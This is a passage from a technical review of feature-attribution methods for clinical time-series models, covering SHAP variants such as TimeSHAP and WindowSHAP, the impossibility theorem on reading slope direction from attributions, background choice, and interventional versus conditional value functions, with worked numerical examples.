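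One of the fictitious patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose estimated risk of stomach or gullet cancer is 31.9%. According to Occlusion-1, difficulty swallowing raises this by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her body mass index lowers it by 2.2. These figures add up to 108 points, more than three times the estimated risk, because each factor has its largest effect when the others are present. Shapley values avoid this overcounting, but each Occlusion-1 figure shows how the model's estimate would change if one input were different. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, the estimate would be about 1%. The figures are still not advice, since a procedure that made swallowing easier would not remove a tumor, and the patient cannot change her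 age to 40, as the age figure assumes.

Rago and colleagues expected the simpler method, Occlusion-1, to do clearly better than SHAP. Participants reported understanding Occlusion-1 better and trusting it more overall, but this advantage disappeared when both methods appeared as charts. Only the written version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP charts, so participants seem to have responded mainly to the plain sentences, each of which included the reference, as in "relative to no difficulty swallowing".

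## TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP and the division of credit over time

A 48-hour lookback window with hourly steps and 20 variables contains 960 cells and therefore $2^{960}$ possible groups of cells, far too many for an exact calculation. Researchers instead combine cells into larger units and switch each unit on or off as a whole. Treating each variable's entire column as one unit gives 20 units and about a million groups, few enough to run the network on every one, while treating each hour as one unit gives 48 units and about $2.8\times10^{14}$ groups. The Shapley axioms hold for whatever units the analyst picks, so they don't help in choosing between them.

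### TimeSHAP

Some early SHAP explanations of recurrent networks changed only the latest row of the grid and left the network's memory of earlier rows untouched. This gives all the credit to the latest measurements, however much the network relied on older ones. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of intensive care mortality that used this method.

TimeSHAP applies KernelSHAP to the whole grid of time steps (rows) and variables (columns). Its reference is a "background event", a row of each variable's average over the training data, repeated for every time step. To calculate attributions for variables, TimeSHAP replaces an absent variable with its average in every row. For time steps, it replaces every value in an absent row with the averages. The two sets of attributions are calculated separately and do not determine the attribution of any single cell. For example,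 lactate can get +0.20 and the last hour +0.30 even if the last lactate value contributed nothing.

Many sequences are too long even for attributions to time steps, so Bento and colleagues prune the distant past. The algorithm cuts the sequence into an old part and a recent part and computes the exact Shapley value of the old part, which takes only four scores:

$$w_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12\bigl[F(\text{old only})-F(\text{neither})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[F(\text{both})-F(\text{recent only})\bigr].$$

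The first cut falls just before the latest time step, and each further cut falls one step earlier. The search stops as soon as the size of $w_{\text{old}}$ drops below a tolerance $\eta$, and everything before the cut becomes a single unit. The search takes little compute because the amount needed grows only linearly with sequence length.

To attribute a prediction to single cells, each holding one variable at one time step, TimeSHAP first prunes the earlier time steps, then finds the variables and time steps whose attributions exceed a second threshold. Only cells that belong to both an important variable and an important time step get their own attribution. The remaining cells of each important variable or time step are grouped into one unit, and two more units hold the pruned past and everything else. In the paper's illustration, this grouping reduces the 600 cells of a grid with 60 time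 steps and 10 variables to 13 units. The method assumes that important cells belong to important variables and important time steps.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on bank fraud data, not clinical data. They used a GRU network to detect account takeovers in about 20 million events, each a login, a payment or a change to account settings. In 1,000 flagged sequences, pruning at $\eta=0.025$ cut the median length from 138.5 units to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. Pruning also reduced the standard deviation of the attributions over ten repeated runs from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which still left the random error about as large as the attributions.

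The latest event received 41% of the credit on average, so earlier events mattered to this network. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the current payment got an attribution of only 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier got 0.48. A change of settings, then a login, then a payment is a known pattern of account theft. Pruning suits data like these because a customer's older history is mostly routine. It is a riskier default in intensive care, where shock on the first day can affect the kidneys on the third.

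### WindowSHAP

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the distant past matters least. It computes a Shapley value for each time window, a stretch of one variable's series shorter than the full lookback window, and divides that value equally among the window's cells. The paper proposes three ways to draw the windows.

Stationary WindowSHAP cuts every series into pieces of equal length. With six-hour pieces, the 960 cells become 160 units. This is still far too many for an exact calculation, but it leaves far fewer values to estimate by sampling.

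Sliding WindowSHAP is meant to treat cells near a boundary better. It moves a window along the series and, at each position, computes one value for the cells inside and one for the cells outside. Each window's inside value is divided by the window's length, and a cell's final attribution is the average of these results over the windows that contain it. Nayebi and colleagues state that attributions in their framework add up to the prediction, but this variant combines results from several calculations, so the total can be wrong. For example, suppose a series has three hours, a two-hour window moves one hour at a time, and only the middle hour affects the model's output, adding 0.30. Both window positions contain that hour, so both get 0.30. Each of the three cells then gets 0.15, for a total of 0.45 instead of 0.30.

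Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with each variable's whole series as one window. It computes the Shapley values, halves every window whose value exceeds a threshold $\delta$, and repeats until no window's value exceeds $\delta$ or the number of windows reaches a limit. The published pseudocode compares the signed value with $\delta$, so a literal implementation never splits a window that strongly lowers the score.

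Nayebi and colleagues used three clinical datasets and trained a GRU-type network on each.

| Data | Grid for one prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 900 patients with traumatic brain injury | 120 hours × 62 variables | Poor function after six months |
| Monitor signals from 25 such patients | 360 ten-second steps × 8 variables | Raised pressure in the skull for at least 15 minutes |
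| 22,988 records from MIMIC-III | 48 hours × 26 variables | Death in the following 48 hours |

The WindowSHAP paper tested the explanations by changing the values with the highest attributions and measuring how much the network's error grew, using 50 random examples per dataset. On the monitor signals, the error grew more than twice as much with WindowSHAP as with KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. On the brain injury records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did about equally well. On MIMIC-III, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead on one of the two measures. One of these tests replaces a value with the series maximum minus that value, so a heart rate of 80 becomes 40 if the patient's maximum was 120. A large error after such a change may only mean that the network performs poorly on unusual inputs.

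The savings in computation are easier to verify. For one patient in the brain injury records, with 7,440 cells, KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and used about 90 GB of memory. Merging ten neighboring hours cut the processor time by 80%. At those speeds, explaining 10,000 patients would take 58 hours instead of 289.

Nayebi and colleagues also argue that windows are easier to understand. For one MIMIC-III patient, KernelSHAP gave scattered positive and negative values to the heart rate cells. Dynamic WindowSHAP produced two windows: an early one that lowered the predicted risk of death, and a later one, with a faster heart rate, that raised it. They explain that the algorithm stopped at two windows because neither contribution exceeded the threshold, which they list as 0.001 for this dataset. The windows are tidier, but their contributions are no larger than a tenth of a percentage point. Nayebi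 and colleagues acknowledge that no single threshold suits every patient and that variables which change at different speeds may need windows of different lengths.

### DynSurvX

Survival models predict how long a patient will live. Doctors may want a new prediction after every visit, and each one needs its own explanation, so speed matters even more. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) saves time by examining only some variables in detail. It first treats each variable's whole history as one unit and keeps only the variables with a large enough share of the total absolute attribution. It then halves the history of each remaining variable and keeps halving any interval with a large share of that variable's credit.

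Nguyen and Guilloux tested the method on simulated patients, on 312 patients with a chronic liver disease and on 3,253 patients with breast cancer. It needed 41 to 80% less computation than WindowSHAP. For the simulated data, they could derive the theoretical importance of each interval, and the method's estimates came closer to it than WindowSHAP's did, although memory limits had forced them to run WindowSHAP on a reduced sample of groups.

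The charts show shares of absolute attributions, so they indicate how much an interval mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. By the paper's definition, the second phase reveals the intervals of one variable while averaging over all the others. If a high lactate affects the prediction only in patients with low blood pressure, the timing shown for lactate is an average over patients with and without low pressure, even when the patient being explained is known to have low pressure.

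### How grouping changes the answer

Suppose a network adds 1 to its score only if blood pressure is low in three consecutive hours, and the reference has normal pressure throughout. If each hour is a separate unit, the hour revealed last completes the set and gets the full credit of 1. Each hour comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If a window boundary falls after the second hour, the first two hours form one unit and the third forms another. Each unit comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Dividing the first unit's value equally between its two hours gives the three hours 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The third hour then looks twice as important as each of the others, solely because of where the boundary fell.

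In general, if the score needs $k$ cells and the analyst merges $m$ of them, their joint credit changes from $m/k$ to $1/(k-m+1)$. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, call such all-or-nothing rules unanimity games and recall the standard result that every value function is a weighted sum of them. If a rule needs only two cells and they are in different windows, merging doesn't change the credit, since each window gets half before and after. The credit can change when a rule needs three or more cells, and a network that responds to sustained changes or trends is likely to contain many such rules.

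Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They add that these conditions are rarely met in practice. In their simulations with a linear model and the conditional value function, the difference between the group's value and the sum grew as the inputs became more correlated, and consecutive hours of a vital sign are among the most correlated clinical inputs. Jullum and colleagues see no gold standard for grouping and suggest computing several explanations with different groups.

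Merging cells into a window can also hide a strong influence. Suppose a network adds 0.10 to its score for each mmol/L by which lactate at 14:00 exceeds lactate at 13:00, and the reference value is 2.5 at both times. A patient with a steady lactate of 5.0 gets +0.25 for the 14:00 cell and −0.25 for the 13:00 cell, so a window that covers both hours gets zero. That total is correct, since a steady lactate gives the same score as the reference. But the network is highly sensitive to both cells, and an increase of 1 mmol/L at 14:00 alone would raise the score by 0.10.

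Nayebi and colleagues count such cancellation as an advantage because they think it shows that the window is insignificant. This is correct if the opposite values are sampling noise, which is common when KernelSHAP has thousands of cells to estimate, but not if the network has learned to compare one hour with the next. Running the network again with only one of the two cells replaced would distinguish these cases.

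Methods that use totals to decide where to look more closely are especially likely to miss such cells. Suppose an episode of low pressure on the first day adds 0.20 to a score, and good readings on the second day subtract 0.19. TimeSHAP first cuts the series just before the last hour. The earlier part has a total of 0.01, which is below the tolerance of 0.025, so TimeSHAP lumps those 47 hours together as unimportant. Dynamic WindowSHAP would also leave a series undivided if its total were near zero. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that the first phase of their method can discard a variable with a strong but brief effect. When they varied the cutoff for one model on the liver data, the results barely changed, but they still recommend repeating this check on other data.

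More elaborate ways of choosing segment boundaries do not clearly help. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of segmenting series such as hand movements, eye movements and the brightness of stars. The number of segments mattered more than how they were placed, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than the sophisticated alternatives. They also found that dividing a segment's value by its length, as WindowSHAP does, improved the results when segments were uneven. Without this division, every cell inherits the full value of its segment, which gives long segments too much total weight.

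Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, merge related variables as well as neighboring time steps into single units. In synthetic data, they planted patterns that covered a few related variables over one stretch of time. The cells their method selected overlapped with the planted ones by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.08 each for KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP. They acknowledge that the test may favor their method, since the planted patterns have the same shape as its units. The advantage may be smaller on hospital data, where the shape of a network's patterns is not known in advance.

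### What "when" can mean

Even with perfectly chosen units, neighboring hours carry almost the same information, and how correlated inputs share credit depends on the value function. Suppose two consecutive heart rates are so similar that learning either one raises the expected score by 0.30, and then learning the other adds nothing. Ordinary Shapley values give each hour 0.15. If we count only orders that run forward in time, the first hour gets 0.30 and the second gets zero, and if we count only backward orders, the second hour gets all the credit.

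*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) shows the effect on real signals. A recurrent network classified one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, as seizure or no seizure. Seizures mostly last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure was either present for the whole second or absent. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the entire recording. Values that respect the order of time fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little once the network had the earlier ones. The first 25 steps got the credit because they came first, even though nothing special happened in the patient's brain during them.

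TimeSHAP's averages, by contrast, ignore the dependence between one hour and the next, so the credit goes to the cells that the network uses. If an LSTM overwrites its memory of heart rate every hour, the last hour gets nearly all the credit, even if the heart rate has been high since the previous evening. Another network could be just as accurate and use the earlier hours. Nguyen and Guilloux found a similar difference among three models with comparable, moderate accuracy on the breast cancer data. One put most weight on early and recent tumor marker values, another on recent values, and the third spread it fairly evenly over time. At most one of these patterns could match the period when the markers were most informative about the patients, and the attributions don't show which.

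*TempShap* (2026), a newer framework for forecasting models, keeps single cells as units and bases their attributions on the model's loss, a measure of its error. This comes closer to showing when a measurement was useful for prediction, but it does not remove the overlap between neighboring hours.

A defensible statement about timing therefore specifies a period, a network and a reference, as in "Compared with average values, this patient's blood pressure between 08:00 and 14:00 raised this network's score by 0.12." One can reasonably add that recent hours mattered more than earlier ones if this holds for several window lengths and after shifting the boundaries by an hour or two. The attributions do not support the claim that the 13:00 reading mattered and the 12:00 reading did not, or that the patient began to deteriorate at 13:00.

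For laboratory values, the natural unit for assigning credit is often one blood test together with its forward-filled copies. Suppose staff measured lactate at 06:00 and again at 12:00. A peak at 10:00 in a cell-by-cell chart may reflect how the network handles that position in the grid, but it cannot reflect a change in lactate, because nobody measured lactate at 10:00.

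## The impossibility theorem on inferring direction from an attribution

Even with sensible units and exact arithmetic, an attribution may not show whether the prediction would rise or fall if a measurement changed. Suppose a risk score contains the term $(m-80)^2/1000$, where $m$ is mean blood pressure in mmHg, and the other inputs contribute separate terms. For a patient at 60, the blood pressure term is 0.4. Blood pressure gets an attribution of +0.4 against a reference of 80, where the term is 0, but 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 against a reference of 110, where the term is 0.9. The slope at 60 is −0.04 per mmHg in both cases, so a slightly higher pressure would lower the score.

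| Patient's pressure | Reference | Attribution | Slope per mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | +0.4 | −0.04 |
| 60 | 110 | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 80 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
| 100 | 110 | −0.5 | +0.04 |

The patients at 60 and 100 get identical attributions although their slopes are opposite. A reader who sees the attribution and the reference, but not the curve, cannot work out the slope.

An attribution can also be large where the slope is close to zero. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019), which deals with recurrent networks, gives the example of a patient with a temperature of 102°F. A small change in that temperature may barely change the predicted risk. But if the reference is the 98°F the doctor saw on the last visit, the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the network may be very sensitive.

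### The reference and the balanced background

SHAP software usually compares a patient with a set of references, called the background. In the example, the attribution is 0.4 minus the average of the blood pressure term over the background. That average depends on the spread of the background pressures as well as their mean. If the pressures have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, the average is 0.225 and the attribution for the patient at 60 is +0.175. If the standard deviation is 25 instead, the average is 0.625 and the attribution is −0.225.

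Clinical researchers choose different references. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with an average healthy one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical investigators, uses the average patient in the data but cautions that this patient may not represent typical cases. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

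Attributions also vary with the random choice of background patients. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan and colleagues (2022) drew random backgrounds from MIMIC-III and found that both the SHAP values and the ranking of variables fluctuated from one draw to the next. Larger backgrounds reduced this noise, but increasing the sample size doesn't help decide which patients to sample from.

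Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, recommend a background in which half the patients died. They trained a plain feed-forward network, not a sequence model, to predict death in hospital from 21 variables in MIMIC-III, where 8.8% of patients died. They computed DeepSHAP values with two backgrounds, one with 8.8% deaths and one with 50%, and plotted them for each patient and variable.

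Fourteen marked points in the first plot broke the general trend, such as a patient whose age contributed in the opposite direction to the trend. Balancing the background made 11 of them follow the trend, and balancing the group of patients being explained fixed two more. The last, a patient with extremely high chloride, seemed to be a genuine outlier. The balanced ranking of variables was also slightly better for choosing a few inputs for a smaller model. Networks using only the top three variables had an area under the ROC curve of 0.747 with the balanced ranking and 0.733 with the original one. With 12 or more variables, the two rankings did equally well.

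These tests do not show that balancing makes the signs more accurate. A point off the trend may be an approximation error or a patient for whom the network combines the inputs in an unusual way, so a tidier plot is not necessarily more faithful. The definition of SHAP values does not specify a correct background, so it gives no basis for Liu and colleagues' statement that an unbalanced background probably leads to overestimated values for patients who died.

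Balancing the background can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose the blood pressure term averages 0.2 among survivors and 0.7 among patients who died. If 8.8% of the background patients died, the background average is 0.244 and the patient at 60 mmHg gets an attribution of +0.156. If 50% died, the average is 0.45 and the same patient gets −0.05. The slope is −0.04 per mmHg in both cases. A balanced background makes sense for comparing a patient with an even mix of survivors and non-survivors, but it doesn't make the sign a better guide to the direction of the slope.

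### Theorem 3.3

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no rule can reliably recover the slope from attributions for every network in a moderately rich class. This holds even if the rule relies only on large attributions or takes the attributions of all the inputs into account.

The theorem covers any attribution method that satisfies the Shapley axioms of efficiency, also called completeness, and linearity. Integrated Gradients satisfies both, and so does SHAP with the interventional value function, the only version of SHAP the theorem covers. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete.

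Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a diagnostic test. The condition to detect is some behavior of the network near the patient, for example that the score rises if blood pressure goes up by a few mmHg. A rule takes the attributions and returns yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the network has the behavior, and its specificity is the probability of a no when the network lacks it. Both refer to the worst case over all networks in the class. Theorem 3.3 states that

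$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 .$$

A biased coin that comes up yes 70% of the time, regardless of the network, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These also add up to 1, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the reference includes values outside the neighborhood of the patient in which the behavior matters, and that the class of models can combine either behavior near the patient with bends of any size further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces can do this, and ReLU networks compute such functions.

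### Bending the model far from the patient

The proof idea can be shown with blood pressure as the only input. Suppose a patient's pressure is 60, the reference is 110, and models A and B both give the patient a score of 0.4. Between 55 and 65, model A's score falls as the pressure rises, while model B's score rises. Above 65, we can draw both curves as we like. If both scores are 0.9 at 110, both models give the patient an attribution of −0.5. If both are 0 at 110, the attribution is +0.4. We can produce any other attribution by changing the scores at 110, without changing either model between 55 and 65.

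With many inputs, the construction proceeds one input at a time. We add to the model a function $b_j(x_j)$ that depends only on input $j$ and is zero near the patient's own value. This leaves the prediction unchanged for the patient and for anyone similar. By linearity, the attribution of input $j$ changes by the attribution of the added piece, which is

$$b_j(x_j)-E[b_j(X_j)] = -E[b_j(X_j)],$$

where the average runs over the reference. The other attributions stay the same, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients give nothing to inputs that the added piece ignores. A larger or smaller bend therefore moves attribution $j$ to any value we want.

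Repeating this for every input produces two models with exactly the same list of attributions, even though one model's score rises with blood pressure and the other's falls. A rule that uses only the list must return yes with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$, which proves the theorem. Using the patient's risk score as well would not help, since both models can give the same score.

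The same argument works for other behaviors. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to finding spurious features, which a model should not be using, and to recourse, which means finding a change to the inputs that would lead to a better decision. If a model's output does not change with blood pressure near the patient's values, blood pressure can still have any attribution, positive, negative or zero.

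With 20 inputs, a value function has a starting score and 1,048,575 other scores, one for each nonempty group of inputs. The Shapley formula reduces these to 20 attributions, which suggests why so much information is lost. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) traces a related failure to the linearity axiom. It proves that, with three or more inputs, one can alter a value function to change which order of revealing the inputs raises the score fastest, without changing its Shapley values.

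### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training does not select networks for having misleading attributions. The theorem therefore leaves open how often the sign of an attribution misleads in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial answer in Proposition 3.10. They show that the sign is wrong with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, even for a very simple family of models. The proof assumes that the reference has mean zero, which is roughly true when the data are standardized and the background is drawn from the training set.

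A similar calculation shows how such numbers can arise. Suppose the patient's value is above the reference and the score follows a line with one bend in it. The slope is $a$ from the reference to the bend and $b$ from the bend to the patient and beyond, and we draw $a$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero. If the stretch after the bend makes up a share $t$ of the distance, the attribution is proportional to $(1-t)a+tb$, while the slope at the patient is simply $b$. The two have opposite signs with probability

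$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

The probability that the sign is wrong is 1/4 if the bend is halfway and approaches 1/2 as the bend moves towards the patient. It is 8% if the bend is close to the reference, with $t=0.8$. So the sign is fairly reliable for inferring the slope when the model is nearly straight between the reference and the patient, but unreliable when the patient is just past a bend.

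In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained the network ten times for each dataset and examined 20 examples. They changed features by up to 10% of their range to measure how the network behaved near each example, then checked how well the attributions predicted this behavior. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity as the threshold for a positive prediction changes. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the curves often ran close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce. Plain gradients and LIME tended to do better, which is unsurprising for such small changes because a gradient measures the slope directly and LIME fits a simple model around the patient.

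*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proves its own impossibility results for simple functions with correlated inputs, argues that the theorem is unsurprising. It objects that the theorem assumes complicated functions with many linear pieces, which nobody would expect a linear summary to capture. The theorem does need flexible models to show that every possible rule for inferring direction fails. But a parabola is enough to show that the rule people actually use, reading direction from the attribution's sign, fails.

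### Models that escape the theorem

Linear models do not satisfy the richness assumption, because a straight line that rises near the patient rises everywhere. A linear model's attribution is the slope times the patient's deviation from the average reference, so dividing by that deviation recovers the slope. Even for a linear model, inferring the slope's sign from the attribution's sign requires knowing whether the patient is above or below the average reference.

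Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, are an intermediate case. The model in the blood pressure example is additive, and one patient's attribution does not reveal the slope. But if we plot many patients' attributions against their blood pressures, using the same background for all, the points trace the curve up to a constant, so the plot shows the slope. In a network with interactions, the points scatter, and a patient's own slope may differ from the trend.

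Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, generalize the point that explanations need simple models. They consider someone who knows only what class a model belongs to and what it predicts for one patient. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that person considers possible to a less complex set, and they measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for shallow ones.

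Günther and colleagues conclude that single-point explanations of complex black-box models provide no tangible information about the model. This conclusion applies to people who receive an explanation and have no other access to the model, so it is too pessimistic for most hospital research, where researchers can run the network and test it. They also show that a single gradient is not a sufficient test, because if the model can be any smooth function, its slope at one point gives no information about its behavior a little further away. They suggest that developers disclose how quickly the model's output can change, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the patient.

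### Querying the network directly

To find out what a network would predict at a higher blood pressure, one can raise the blood pressure in the input and run the network again. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call the result a forward marginal effect:

$$\mathrm{fME}=F(x_j+h,\;x_{-j})-F(x).$$

Here $h$ is the size of the step, such as 10 mmHg, and $x_{-j}$ is all the other inputs, held fixed. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer this to the derivative because a derivative can mislead about any step of realistic size. In the blood pressure example, the slope of −0.04 at 60 gives a predicted change of −0.4 for an increase of 10 mmHg, but the true change is −0.3. For an increase of 50 mmHg, the predicted change is −2.0, but the score rises by 0.5. They therefore also measure how far the model departs from a straight line over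 the step. Trying several steps in both directions serves much the same purpose.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend evaluating the model repeatedly once the question is precise, and they prove that enough evaluations can answer it. As a rough guide to how many are needed, suppose the score fails to rise for at least 10% of the possible small increases in an input. The probability that 50 randomly chosen increases all miss these exceptions is then at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Fifty runs of a network take much less compute than a SHAP calculation over hundreds of cells.

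Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, queried intensive care mortality models in this way. They started with five real patients who survived and had healthy vital signs. For each patient, they replaced one vital sign over all 48 hours with values scattered around a chosen level, then varied that level across the whole range in the data. For systolic blood pressure, an LSTM gave a U-shaped curve, with higher predicted risk at both low and high pressures. The curve's slope is therefore negative for some patients and positive for others, as in the example.

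Many of the other curves were nearly flat or rose at only one end. The LSTM did not assign high risk to low oxygen saturation. A second LSTM, which processes each variable separately before combining them, gave rapid breathing an average risk of 0.05, below the alert threshold of 0.22. When one vital sign was critically abnormal, the two networks detected the danger in 38% and 22% of test cases. The curves apply to otherwise healthy patients. The same networks might respond differently to a patient already in shock, so an analyst explaining one patient's prediction should start from that patient's own grid.

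### Changing a vital sign in a sequence

In a sequence, "raise the blood pressure" can mean several things, and a network may respond differently to each.

| Change to the grid | What it measures | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 mmHg at 14:00 only | Response to one reading | May look like a measurement error |
| Add 10 mmHg in each of the last six hours | Response to a sustained change | Creates a jump where the change begins |
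| Add an amount that grows from 0 to 10 mmHg | Response to a trend | Depends on the length of the rise |
| Set every hour to 75 mmHg | Response to a constant level | Erases the patient's own ups and downs |

*Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) takes the approach in the last row. It replaces all of a variable's recent values with one fixed value, recomputes the forecast, and repeats this with other values to obtain a curve. This technique is called individual conditional expectation (ICE). *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends ICE plots for seeing the pattern of a feature's effect, and SHAP for breaking down one patient's estimate. For a patient whose pressure is falling, adding a constant to the recent values is usually better than replacing them, because it preserves the fall.

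Some changes produce a patient who could not exist. Mean pressure is roughly one third of systolic plus two thirds of diastolic pressure, so a patient at 90/45 has a mean of about 60. If the analyst raises the mean to 75 without changing the other two, the network receives a contradictory row, and its response may reflect the contradiction rather than the higher pressure. Changing all three, to 105/60 with a mean of 75, avoids this. Systolic pressure must also stay above diastolic, oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, and a change to a laboratory result must also apply to its forward-filled copies.

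A possible change can still be unusual. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that models are unreliable where they had few training examples, and a heart rate of 150 with otherwise perfect vital signs may be such a case. The analyst can reduce this risk by looking for real patients with similar values and limiting the step to the range they cover. Pias and colleagues also changed several related vital signs together, which gives more realistic patients, but the analyst can then no longer credit the result to blood pressure alone. Where a rise in pressure would normally slow the heart, it is worth running one version with the heart rate fixed and another with it lowered.

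Even a realistic query measures the network's response, not the effect of a treatment. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) tested models that forecast a patient's next measurements from past measurements and drug doses. The researchers set the doses to zero, or swapped them between patients, and checked whether each forecast moved in the direction of the drug's known action. Forecasts from ordinary sequence models did so less than half the time. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so these networks had learned to treat a high dose as a sign of severe illness. As a result, a drug that raises blood pressure could lower the forecast pressure.

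## Two correlated vital signs under two definitions of an absent input

A Shapley calculation creates thousands of records that the analyst doesn't see, each keeping some of a patient's values and replacing the rest. The interventional value function draws the replacements without regard to the kept values, so a record can contain blood pressures that contradict each other. The conditional value function draws replacements that fit the kept values. When inputs are correlated, the choice between the two functions can reverse the sign of an attribution.

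Suppose a model takes two inputs, a patient's mean blood pressure now ($x_1$) and an hour ago ($x_2$). Both are in standard units, so 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Across patients, the two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. One patient has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1.5$. If the average is 80 mmHg and the standard deviation is 10 mmHg, this patient's pressure fell from 95 to 85 mmHg.

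### Deriving the two answers

The Shapley formula needs four scores, and the two definitions disagree about only one of them.

| Known inputs | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Current pressure only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Earlier pressure only | 0 | 1.35 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only the earlier pressure is known, the interventional calculation draws the current pressure from all patients, whose average is 0. The conditional calculation draws it only from patients whose pressure was 1.5 an hour ago. For standardised Gaussian inputs, the average current pressure of these patients is the correlation times the earlier value, $0.9\times1.5=1.35$.

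Under the interventional definition, the current pressure adds 0.5 in either order and the earlier one adds nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional definition, they are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0)+(0.5-1.35)\bigr]=-0.175,$$
$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1.35-0)+(0.5-0.5)\bigr]=+0.675.$$

Both pairs sum to 0.5. The current pressure's attribution turns negative because of the ordering in which it comes second. Given a pressure of 95 mmHg an hour ago, the expected current pressure is about 93.5, so the actual reading of 85 lowers the expected output by 0.85. That outweighs the 0.5 it adds when it comes first. The earlier pressure's attribution is positive because it predicts the current pressure, which the model uses. The slope for the current pressure is still 1 for every patient.

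Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model with two such inputs and weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Here it reduces to $x_1-0.45x_2$, which leaves $0.45x_2$ for the earlier pressure. The example patient is somewhat unusual, since only about 3% of patients at 1.5 would drop to 0.5 or below within the hour. But the same formula implies that the current pressure's attribution has the opposite sign to the reading itself in about 10% of all patients, and that the ignored input gets the larger attribution in 36%. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, simulated this same model with a correlation of 0.85, and the ignored input came first for more than 30% of 500 data points.

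### The case for the interventional definition

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong definition in theory and then computed the right one as an approximation. They distinguish a patient's real blood pressure from the number that someone feeds into the program. Real pressures an hour apart move together, but anyone can type in a new number for one and leave the other alone. The inputs are the causes of the program's output, so the way to measure the effect of an input is to set it and let the others vary as they usually do:

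$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and means setting a variable from outside rather than observing it. Setting an input breaks its correlation with the absent inputs but keeps the correlations among the absent inputs. The argument concerns only the program, so it requires no knowledge of physiology. The intervention changes only a number in a computer, so calling the attributions "interventional" does not make them evidence about treatment.

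Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model like the one above, with two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and the conditional definition gives 0.25 to the input that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues consider this a failure, because an explanation of a program should give nothing to an input that the program doesn't use. The result doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, not the model. In the two-pressure example, revealing the earlier pressure moves the conditional score from 0 to 1.35, so the earlier pressure is not a null player in that game.

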